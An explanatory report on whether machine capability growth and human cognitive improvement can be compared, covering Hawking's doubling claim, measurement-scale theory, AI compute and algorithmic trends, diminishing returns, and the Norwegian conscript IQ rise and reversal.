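# Machine capability growth and human cognitive improvement: can the two rates be compared?

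## The claim that machines improve faster, and what a fair comparison needs

People often say that machines are getting smarter faster than humans are. They usually point to the long-running doubling of computing power, while human abilities change slowly, if at all. Researchers have measured some aspects of both human and machine ability, using IQ tests (standardised tests of reasoning and knowledge), chess ratings, surveys of adult skills and test suites built for artificial intelligence. Whether these measurements allow a fair comparison depends on what "smarter" means and what kind of number each test produces.

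A much-quoted version of the claim comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in an interview with the German magazine *Focus* in September 2001. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, a report for the *Independent*, quoted him as saying, "In contrast with our intellect, computers double their performance every 18 months." *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a news report from Berlin, carried the same sentence, but the *Observer* article by Paton Walsh (2001), *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, gave the doubling time as one month.

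A correction appeared two weeks later in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). Angelica had asked Hawking for his original text and attributed the differences to a translation from English into German and back. Hawking had written that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because it would take about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code. He wrote, "By contrast, computers double their speed and memories every 18 months." The *Daily Telegraph* printed the same answer in October, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001).

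The correction adds a figure for humans, which the newspaper sentence lacks. Hawking's own text gives 18 years, roughly the time a genetically altered child takes to grow up. This delay doesn't measure how much cleverer the child would be. The 18 months given for machines is a doubling time. Something that doubles every 18 months doubles twelve times in 18 years, growing about 4,000-fold, but nobody can turn the 18-year delay into a rate of human improvement without knowing the size of the genetic effect. Hawking later repeated the contrast to the Financial Times (*Hawking warns on rise of the machines*), adding that "slow biological evolution" limits human beings. The speed of evolution is a different quantity from the time a child takes to grow up.

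Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of computing, replied within days. *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001) accepted that machines were improving at an accelerating rate, but called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow" and added that a DNA-based brain would stay slow and limited however its genes were changed. Kurzweil endorsed Hawking's other proposal, direct links between brains and computers, but expected even these to keep people level with machines for only a couple of extra decades.

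This exchange mixes a claim about rates with a claim about order. Machines *outpace* people if they improve faster over the same period, and *overtake* them if they move from below to above them on the same scale. Machines could therefore outpace people for decades and still be behind. *Worries Hawking* records that Hawking made a claim about order at a London conference in 2015, when he said that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years.

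### What the claim leaves open

Neither version of Hawking's claim names an ability, and the choice of ability can settle the comparison in advance. Choosing mental arithmetic, for example, would settle it in favor of machines. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper on how to define intelligence for machines, that memory and arithmetic once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence and still appear in some intelligence tests, although both are trivial for a computer.

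A fair comparison also needs to specify which people the machines are compared with. The human reference group might be average adults, trained professionals or the best performers in the world, and a chess program that beats the first group can lose to every member of the third. Machine trends usually follow the frontier, meaning the best system available at each date, while human trends usually follow an average over a large sample. The frontier cannot fall as long as older systems remain available, but an average can go down as well as up. One release by one laboratory can also raise the frontier overnight, whereas a population's average moves only when a great many people change. Comparing the two trends is a little like comparing the marathon world record with the typical jogger's time. It would be fairer to compare the best machines with the best people, or average machines with average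 people.

A fair comparison also needs the same years for humans and machines, or a reason why different years are acceptable. Most measured changes in human scores span decades, and in some countries the average rose for a long time and then stopped. Many of the AI measurements cover only a few years.

Finally, a person can work with or without a tool such as an AI system. Hawking's remedy blurs this distinction, since he wanted computers to "add to human intelligence". If what a person can do with a computer counts as that person's ability, then part of every machine gain is also a human gain. Kurzweil cited the roboticist Hans Moravec for the view that a hybrid brain would eventually be almost entirely non-biological, in which case human and machine could hardly be compared as separate parties.

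### What "intelligence" means in the measurements

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Chollet recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different answers when asked for one in 1986, and Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions from the literature. Work such as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still seeks a single definition that covers both people and AI. To interpret the measurements, though, it is enough to distinguish three senses of the word, because what counts as progress depends on which one is used.

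In psychology, intelligence usually means a general factor, often written *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and *g* is a statistical summary of that tendency rather than something researchers observe directly. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, that results are stable over a person's life, and that they predict academic performance well. Progress in this sense means a rise in *g*, which should show up across the whole range of tests, not only on a few that people have practised.

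AI models have a general factor too. In *General capability*, an essay on why AI capability lacks a proper measuring scale, Lewis (2026) notes that models which do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) tend to do well on others. But he thinks this factor is different from the human one. He expects that if models took IQ tests and people took AI benchmarks, the results would still carry some signal, but much less, because each factor depends on similarities among the members of its group. If he is right, a model that improves on the models' factor does not necessarily improve on the human one.

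A second sense is performance on a stated set of tasks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Legg and Hutter made the set as broad as possible: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version adds up the reward an agent would expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, with a technical limit on total reward. Each environment's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, so simpler environments count for more. The result is an absolute score that doesn't refer to any human population. However, no one can calculate it, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.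 In practice, researchers choose a finite list of tasks and count progress as doing more of them or doing them more reliably, so the result depends a good deal on which tasks they choose.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at tasks, because a developer can raise a system's skill to almost any level with enough built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided that both began with the same built-in knowledge. By the same definition, a machine whose scores rise only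 because it received more training data has not become more intelligent.

These two senses can give very different results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on the puzzle benchmark that Chollet built to test his definition and finds systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. This worry is fair for the benchmark but less so for the definition, which could in principle be tested with other tasks.

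Hawking's speed and memory fit none of the three senses. They are resources that a machine may or may not turn into ability.

### What an IQ score can and cannot express

Once the ability and the people are settled, we still need to know which comparisons the numbers support. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an *ordinal* scale, such as mineral hardness, only order has meaning, so any new numbers that keep the minerals in the same order work equally well. On an *interval* scale, differences also have meaning. Ten degrees Celsius is the same step anywhere on the thermometer, and we can change only the unit and the zero point, as we do when converting to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, so we can change only the unit. "Twice as much" makes sense only on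 a ratio scale, and Stevens adds that only there can we properly take logarithms.

A doubling time requires a ratio scale. Operations per second form one, so it is meaningful to say that a computer has doubled its speed. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, but added that they "try to approximate interval scales". He seems never to have been sure. In a later version of his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, raw test scores are ordinal, while "standard scores", the family that includes IQ, appear under interval with a question mark.

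Statisticians have attacked Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its use as a guide for statistical software and complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. Stevens granted that psychologists get fruitful results from averages that his rules forbid. Comparing people and machines requires only a more modest use of his scheme, which is to check whether a conclusion still holds after someone renumbers the scale in an equally defensible way.

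The way IQ scores are calculated shows why the check matters. The original quotient, which the psychologist William Stern introduced, was a ratio. An examiner estimated a child's "mental age" from the test, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. As Legg and Hutter explain, psychologists have since discredited mental age, which never suited adults. Modern scores are based on rank. Testers add up a person's answers, find where the total falls among people of the same age, and convert that rank to a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) that is usually 15. A person who does better than 84 per cent of the age group gets 115, and one who does better than about 98 per cent gets 130.

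IQ points are therefore equally spaced only because the testers chose a bell curve. *General capability* states that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by stipulation. The zero point is also a convention. If the testers had chosen a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average person would score 0 and half of humanity would score below that. So a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than the average person, and doubling an IQ has no meaning beyond the arithmetic. On the bell curve, roughly one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive.

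IQ is a relative scale, so the average of each newly tested generation is 100 by construction. Researchers can see a rise between generations only if they keep an old test and its norms fixed. Legg and Hutter saw a similar problem with machines. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the distribution of performance keeps changing with the technology, so a score relative to other machines would mean something different every year. They therefore wanted an absolute measure.

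AI benchmarks have the same difficulty, even though "60 per cent correct" looks like a ratio. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 per cent better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* attributes this to the choice of questions. If the designers happen to include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small gain in ability around that level produces a large jump in the score.

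Before the question of units arises, a fair comparison also needs measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of any given score, whichever group or year they come from. Without it, a test can't reliably show even which of two groups has more ability.

Chess is the clearest case of invariance failing between people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn, and chess strength is decent evidence of that capacity. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine, whose strength may come from its programmers or from brute-force search. Invariance can also fail between people. A memory athlete who trains to repeat hundreds of digits has not become a general genius, as *General capability* observes, though an untrained person with the same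 digit span would be remarkable.

How much this matters depends on what "intelligence" means. Someone who cares only about performance on the stated tasks can take the scores at face value, because being good at chess more or less means winning chess games. But conclusions about *g* or the capacity to learn require invariance, which anyone drawing them has to argue for.

### Gains, order and crossing time

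In an invented example that assumes invariance, the human average on a single scale rises from 100 to 106 over ten years, while the best machine rises from 10 to 15. The table shows which improved faster, both in the original points and after two relabellings that keep the scores in the same order.

| Scale | People | Gain | Machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 100 → 106 | 6 | 10 → 15 | 5 |
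| Logarithm (base 10) | 2.000 → 2.025 | 0.025 | 1.000 → 1.176 | 0.176 |
| Square | 10,000 → 11,236 | 1,236 | 100 → 225 | 125 |

Measured in points, people have gained slightly more than the machine. In logarithms, which amount to comparing percentages, the machine has gained seven times as much as people, and in squares people have gained ten times as much as the machine. If the scale is only ordinal, the data give no reason to prefer one row over another. The order is the same in every row, with people above the machine at both the start and the end. If the machine one day passes the human average, it will do so on the same date in every row.

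The choice of row affects real forecasts. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the benefit of a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It models the benefit in two ways, as a twentyfold better rank among people in a profession and as a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the two agree only well above the middle of the profession. Moving from the top 1 in 2 to the top 1 in 40 is a gain of about 2 standard deviations, while moving from the top 1 in 20 to the top 1 in 400 is a gain of about 1.2. The next two twentyfold steps add about 0.9 and 0.7, so a machine whose rank keeps improving by the same factor gains fewer standard deviations each time.

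Some comparisons of gains hold however the scale is relabelled, namely those in which one group's range on the scale contains the other's. If a machine starts below the people and finishes above them, it has covered their whole range and more, so its gain is larger however the scale is stretched. Overtaking therefore shows which group gained more over a period that spans it, but not over the years before or after. This reasoning does not apply to the worked example, where there is a gap between the two ranges.

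*General capability* also concedes that people can often rank gaps roughly without units. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Very lopsided gains might be comparable in the same rough way, but a gain of six points against one of five is not lopsided enough.

A better way to compare speed is to fix two marks on the scale and measure how many years each group takes to get from the lower to the higher. This quantity has no standard name, so this report calls it *crossing time*. Suppose the human average took twenty years to go from 100 to 106, and a machine later did the same in two. Replacing the scores with their base-10 logarithms changes the marks to 2.000 and 2.025, and squaring them gives 10,000 and 11,236, but neither changes the dates on which each group passed the marks. Stevens noted that lengths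 of time form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that the machine got from one mark to the other ten times as fast.

Crossing times can be compared only if both groups have covered the same stretch. In the example from the table, they have not, because the machine has never been between 100 and 106 and the records of the human average contain nothing between 10 and 15. This problem is likely to be common, since a machine may spend years far below the human average and then pass quickly through the narrow band in which that average has moved. A crossing time also applies only to its own pair of marks, and a different pair may change the ratio or even reverse which group is faster. Machines also arrive as separate releases, so if one model scores 90 and its successor, six months later, scores 120, we know only that the crossing from 100 to 106 took at most six months.

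## Computing power set beside IQ scores

Estimating when machines will overtake people requires a scale that measures both. The blog post *Moore's Law vs The Flynn Effect* (2010) compared people and machines without one. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every 18 months to two years. The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next during the twentieth century.

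The post's first graph shows the number of components on a single chip, and its second shows how many transistors the whole semiconductor industry shipped. Both have logarithmic axes, on which steady doubling looks like a straight line. The third graph shows the scores of Norwegian conscripts on an IQ measure. Transistor shipments grew about 2,000-fold between 1988 and 2004, doubling every 18 months or slightly less. The conscripts' average rose from 100 in 1954 to 110 in 2002, which the post converts to 0.2 per cent a year, and then to a doubling time of about 350 years.

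The 350-year doubling time for IQ depends on where the scale puts zero, which is a convention. So does the ratio of 350 years to 18 months, which suggests that machines improve about 230 times as fast as people. The conscripts' gain of ten IQ points is two-thirds of a standard deviation on the usual scale. Psychologists also use scales with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, on which the same test answers would have taken the conscripts from 50 to 56.7, with a doubling time of about 266 years. On a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which is common for the separate parts of an IQ test, they would have gone from 10 to 12, with a doubling time of about 180 years. On a scale with a mean of zero, there is no doubling time.

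The axes also measure different kinds of things. Total shipments describe the size of an industry, so their human counterpart would be the number of people alive (the post includes a joke about a "transistor population"). Even the number of components per chip measures a resource, while an IQ score measures performance. According to the post, the human gains came from spending on children, research into child development and better nutrition. Growth in these inputs would be a closer match for the growth in transistors.

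### How fast the machine inputs are growing

Writers quote the growth of computing power as doubling times, percentages or multiples. These are easier to compare when converted to orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Doubling every 18 months is 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, and growing fivefold every year is 0.70.

Moore's law comes in several versions. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a doubling time of 18 months for speed and capacity, or roughly ten-billion-fold growth in fifty years. *Summary*, an online digest of a philosophy paper by David Thorstad, puts the transistor count of the best circuits at 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or a doubling every two years. Over half a century, the two versions differ by a factor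 of about 300.

For AI, the more relevant input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4- to 6-fold. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026 and finds growth of 3.5-fold a year, but warns that the slope depends on which models are included. At either rate, training compute has grown several times faster than Moore's law. Higher spending explains most of the difference. Epoch AI also reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

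The third input is better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and estimates of its growth vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, halves every 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold growth a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

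Part of this spread comes from the method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the improvement in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity growth in a similar way. The estimate depends on the measure of capability researchers choose and how they think compute affects it. It also cannot serve as independent evidence about why capability rose, because it was calculated from the rise.

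The rate also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over ten years with the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give. However, its own analysis suggests that the algorithmic gain could be only 20-fold at a small scale of 10^16 operations. Much of the improvement helps only developers who have a great deal of compute.

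*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors. Better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, more investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
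|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per circuit, 1972–2022 | 1.4× | 2 years | 0.15 |
| Moore's law in the CITP version | 1.6× | 18 months | 0.20 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Frontier training compute since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 months | 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
| Algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 9 months | 0.40 (0.14–0.90) |
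| Algorithmic efficiency (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× (1–50×) | 4.6 months | 0.78 (0–1.7) |
| Effective compute (Genewein and colleagues) | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 |

These doubling times are meaningful, but none of them tells us how much more a machine can do.

### What a tenfold increase in compute has bought

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the link between computing power and performance in five fields. For each field, they collected historical records of the systems' computing power and performance, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of that line is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

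| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0–100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Wells that strike oil or gas | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

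Elo ratings predict results between players, and a player rated 100 points above another should take about 64 per cent of the points.

Some rows are more reliable than others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and could work out the compute from only five. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because of missing or implausible data, leaving only BP, whose figure is adjusted for drilling getting harder every year. The chess data are better, although the paper gives the total growth in chess computing power as a factor of 10^8 in one place and 140 in another. Only the first is consistent with its estimate of 38 per cent growth a year since 1957.

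A high share of "variation explained" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because computing power and performance both rose over the decades, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Thompson and colleagues therefore base their causal claim on engineering experiments, such as a weather service running the same forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether it improves. They also note that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, presumably because they worked. More computing power does help, but the slopes probably include some of the effect of better algorithms, which arrived over the same years. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, which is not far below 242.

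The paper's main claim is that linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing power. Its own data don't quite settle this, because a power law, in which a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a fixed factor, fits about as well. Thompson and colleagues found that it explains less of the variation in chess and oil and more in Go. Both fits imply steeply diminishing returns. The power law makes little sense for Elo ratings, which have no true zero. For three-day forecast error, which does have one, it implies that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 8 per cent, so halving the error would take roughly 300 million times as much computing power.

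### Steady doublings and steady gains

Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute, by *b* points for every tenfold increase, and compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year. Performance then rises by *b* × *g* points a year. In chess, *b* is 242 and *g* is 0.14, which gives 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues measured. If the same slope held for a program whose compute grew fivefold every year, the program would gain about 169 points a year. After a decade it would use nearly ten million times as much compute and still gain 169 points a year.

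Steady progress of this kind requires compute to keep multiplying. If a developer instead added its starting amount of compute every year, the first tenfold increase would take 9 years, the second another 90 and the third another 900. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law ends, because each further gain would cost many times more than the last.

Even with diminishing returns to compute, machines can improve at a steady rate that is very fast compared with people's. The Norwegian conscripts gained about 0.2 IQ points a year. If machines and people could share an IQ scale, and machine scores rose with the logarithm of training compute, machines would match that pace at the current growth rate by gaining only 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. With any larger gain, they would improve faster than the conscripts did. A graph of transistor counts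 doesn't show how many points machines would gain per tenfold increase, so the comparison in the 2010 post leaves out the most important number.

In his series for Princeton CITP, Felten uses the same diminishing returns to argue against the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day explode in capability. The argument for an explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines. Felten treats this as a claim about growth rates. He notes that computer chess ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. He then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess.

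In Felten's model, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with a million units of intelligence would improve only twice as fast as one with a thousand, since the logarithms are 6 and 3. Over time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential. He thinks the first model is very plausible but says we can't know whether it is right. Both models also need a ratio scale for intelligence, which no intelligence test provides.

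Some readers objected that the straight line in chess was an artefact of the rating system. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that replacing each Elo rating with its exponential would turn linear growth into exponential growth while predicting the same results between players. Felten still prefers Elo as the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and use it to divide players into classes 200 points wide. This defence seems weak, since officials chose those classes to sort human players and had no reason to care whether the steps were equal amounts of intelligence. A commenter replied that we really have only an order of players. Felten granted that this is arguably correct for chess, but thought error rates were a natural measure for many other tasks.

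Even with error rates, progress looks different depending on what we plot. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* describes a machine whose error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays the same. Felten assumes that people do the task until the machine is better at it. If people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and the machine's error rate halves every year, the machine adds nothing until it matches them. It then achieves half of the remaining possible improvement within a year and three-quarters within two. The error rate falls smoothly, but the value of the work rises sharply around the time the machine overtakes people and then levels off.

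Genewein and colleagues write that if linear growth in capability takes exponential growth in effective compute, "AI progress would be slow", whereas if capability is proportional to effective compute, it will grow exponentially too. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate they use, capability would rise by ten equal steps in a decade under the first assumption and by a factor of ten billion under the second. They expect something between the two, or possibly faster growth if AI speeds up AI research, but say that nobody can give a definitive answer. I think "slow" is misleading, since the ten steps could be small or enormous. The factor of ten billion could simply mean running ten billion times as many copies of today's systems. Genewein and colleagues note that extra copies don't make an individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of them might achieve much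 more than one.

Diminishing returns can affect research as well as performance. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. According to the paper's digest, if intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and they evidently are not. The broader point is reasonable, although "33 million times more intelligent" is no more meaningful than a doubled IQ.

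The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimated that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The exponential growth in chips has therefore depended on rapidly growing human effort. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could eventually supply the extra researchers. If one AI system could do a researcher's job and effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would take little more than a year to run 18 times as many for the same cost, or slightly longer without the growth in investment. That would help only with the thinking, and the experiments would still take time.

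### Measuring brains in operations per second

Another way to put people and machines on one scale is to estimate how many operations per second a brain performs. The unit is appealing because it allows ratios and computer speed is already measured in it. Forecasters have used such estimates to predict when computers will have enough power for human-level AI.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are extremely uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that they vary by orders of magnitude depending on what researchers measure and how, and that modest changes in the assumptions can move a forecast by decades. If compute doubles every 18 months, each tenfold increase in the estimate delays the date when machines match the brain's computing power by about five years, so two estimates that differ by a factor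 of 10,000 give dates about twenty years apart. If compute grows fivefold every year, the same difference moves the date by only about six years, though the estimates themselves are no more accurate.

The units also differ, because training compute is a total number of operations, while the estimate for the brain is a rate. To compare them, someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's life count as training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, but it isn't clear whether to include sleep or the evolution that shaped the brain.

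Even a perfect estimate of the brain's operations per second would not show that a machine with equal hardware had equal ability, because ability also depends on the program. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power.

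Measuring operations per second would also miss most human progress. Norwegian conscripts in 2002 presumably had much the same brains as those in 1954, so this measure would show almost no change over those 48 years, even though their scores rose by ten points. Machines would improve faster than people on this measure almost by definition.

### How well compute predicts progress

Compute is still relevant to ability. A forecaster in 2020 who expected models with far more training compute to be far more capable would have done well, and some of the strongest evidence for the link comes from language models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects,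 controlling for release date and developer.

A study of 809 models attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. The compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, whereas shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of only 7.5. In the study's calculations, scale alone can account for the entire improvement in the best score. Across all the models, though, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation. Two models from the same developer can differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency, and among major developers the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Compute is therefore a much better guide to how the best models improve than to how good any particular model is.

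The relationship they find is also logarithmic. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would rise to 69 per cent with ten times the compute, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times. The gains are equal in log-odds but shrink in percentage points as the model approaches a perfect score. The evidence that compute predicts progress therefore largely agrees with the evidence for diminishing returns, because both describe the same curve.

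The slope of that curve can also change. Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, so the faster gains seem to come from a change in how developers use compute. Someone extrapolating from training compute alone would probably not have predicted them.

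## Generational change on an unchanged test: Norwegian conscripts and the Flynn effect

The 2010 blog post compared transistor counts with the scores of Norwegian conscripts, which form one of the longest records of human test performance. Norway's armed forces have tested the country's young men every year since 1954, usually in the year they turn 18, and the test has stayed almost the same. Researchers can therefore compare men born decades apart on the same questions. Ordinary IQ tests hide such changes because the average score is reset to 100.

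The test takes 53 minutes and has three parts. In the figure matrices, conscripts work out which piece completes a pattern of shapes. In the word similarities, they identify synonyms. The last part covers arithmetic and mathematical reasoning. The armed forces combine the three scores into one measure of general mental ability and report it in nine bands. According to *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, a study that used these scores, each band corresponds to 7.5 IQ points.

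Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) point out in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* that the test has changed a little. The armed forces modernised the arithmetic questions in the mid-1960s and made them multiple choice in the 1990s, close to when scores stopped rising. Multiple choice lets people guess, so by itself it should have raised the arithmetic scores, but they fell. The new format probably doesn't explain the fall, although it may differ from the old one in other ways.

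### The rise, the peak and the fall

Average scores rose until 1993 and then declined. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, looked at the three parts separately and found that the rise came mainly from the matrices and the decline mainly from words and mathematics. RiotIQ, a test company, adds in its summary of the same title that matrices scores have stayed roughly level since the peak and that mathematics scores have fallen below their 1957 level.

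The 2010 post used 1954 and 2002 as its end points. These years lie on either side of the peak, so its average gain of 0.2 points a year combines a faster rise with the beginning of a fall. The series is also harder to interpret after 2008, when the armed forces began to screen out some men before the test and to include women.

Even the plateau in matrices scores is open to doubt. Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024), in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, found that this part of the test measures poorly at the upper end of the scale. It may have a ceiling, a point beyond which it cannot tell better performers apart. If many conscripts were already close to the maximum by 1993, any later improvement would barely show.

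But a ceiling is unlikely to explain the whole Nordic pattern. Denmark has used its own conscript test since 1957, and before 1998 fewer than 10 per cent of the men answered more than 85 per cent of the questions correctly, which left plenty of room to improve. Danish scores still stagnated in the 1990s and later fell. Wahlkrantz and Melin's review also covers Finland, where scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined, and Sweden, where spatial scores rose between the 1970s and the early 1990s while verbal scores did not change.

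### Comparing brothers

Some researchers have suggested a genetic cause for the decline. If people with low ability have more children than others, average inherited ability will gradually fall, and improvements in schooling, nutrition and health might have hidden that fall until their benefits ran out. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of the Ragnar Frisch Centre for Economic Research in Oslo tested this by comparing brothers. Full brothers have the same two parents, so older and younger brothers have equal inherited ability on average. A change in which families have the most children can therefore shift the national average without producing a trend between brothers.

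The data covered the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, matched to official records of their parents and siblings. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain how they separated the two kinds of trend. They tracked change across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. This average rose from men born in 1962 to those born in 1975, who reached conscription age around 1993, and then fell just as clearly.

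They measured the trend within families in two ways. The simpler method used every available score and assumed that each family has its own average, around which brothers vary according to birth order, birth year and chance. Birth order matters because later-born sons typically score below their older brothers. After the model adjusted for this, scores still rose clearly by birth year until around 1975 and then declined. But the decline was substantially smaller than the one across families, so some other cause could explain the difference.

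The second method used only families whose first two children were both boys, and it made three further corrections:

- The brother of a very high scorer usually scores above average but lower than him, because part of any extreme score is luck that the two don't share.
- The gap between first-born and second-born sons can itself change over the years, for example if more younger brothers finish secondary school.
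- Towards the end of the period more men had no score at all, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the decline.

With these corrections, the trends across and within families matched fully. Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded that any genetic effect over the period was negligible. They also checked directly whether low-scoring men were having more children than others, as had been supposed, and found that they were having fewer.

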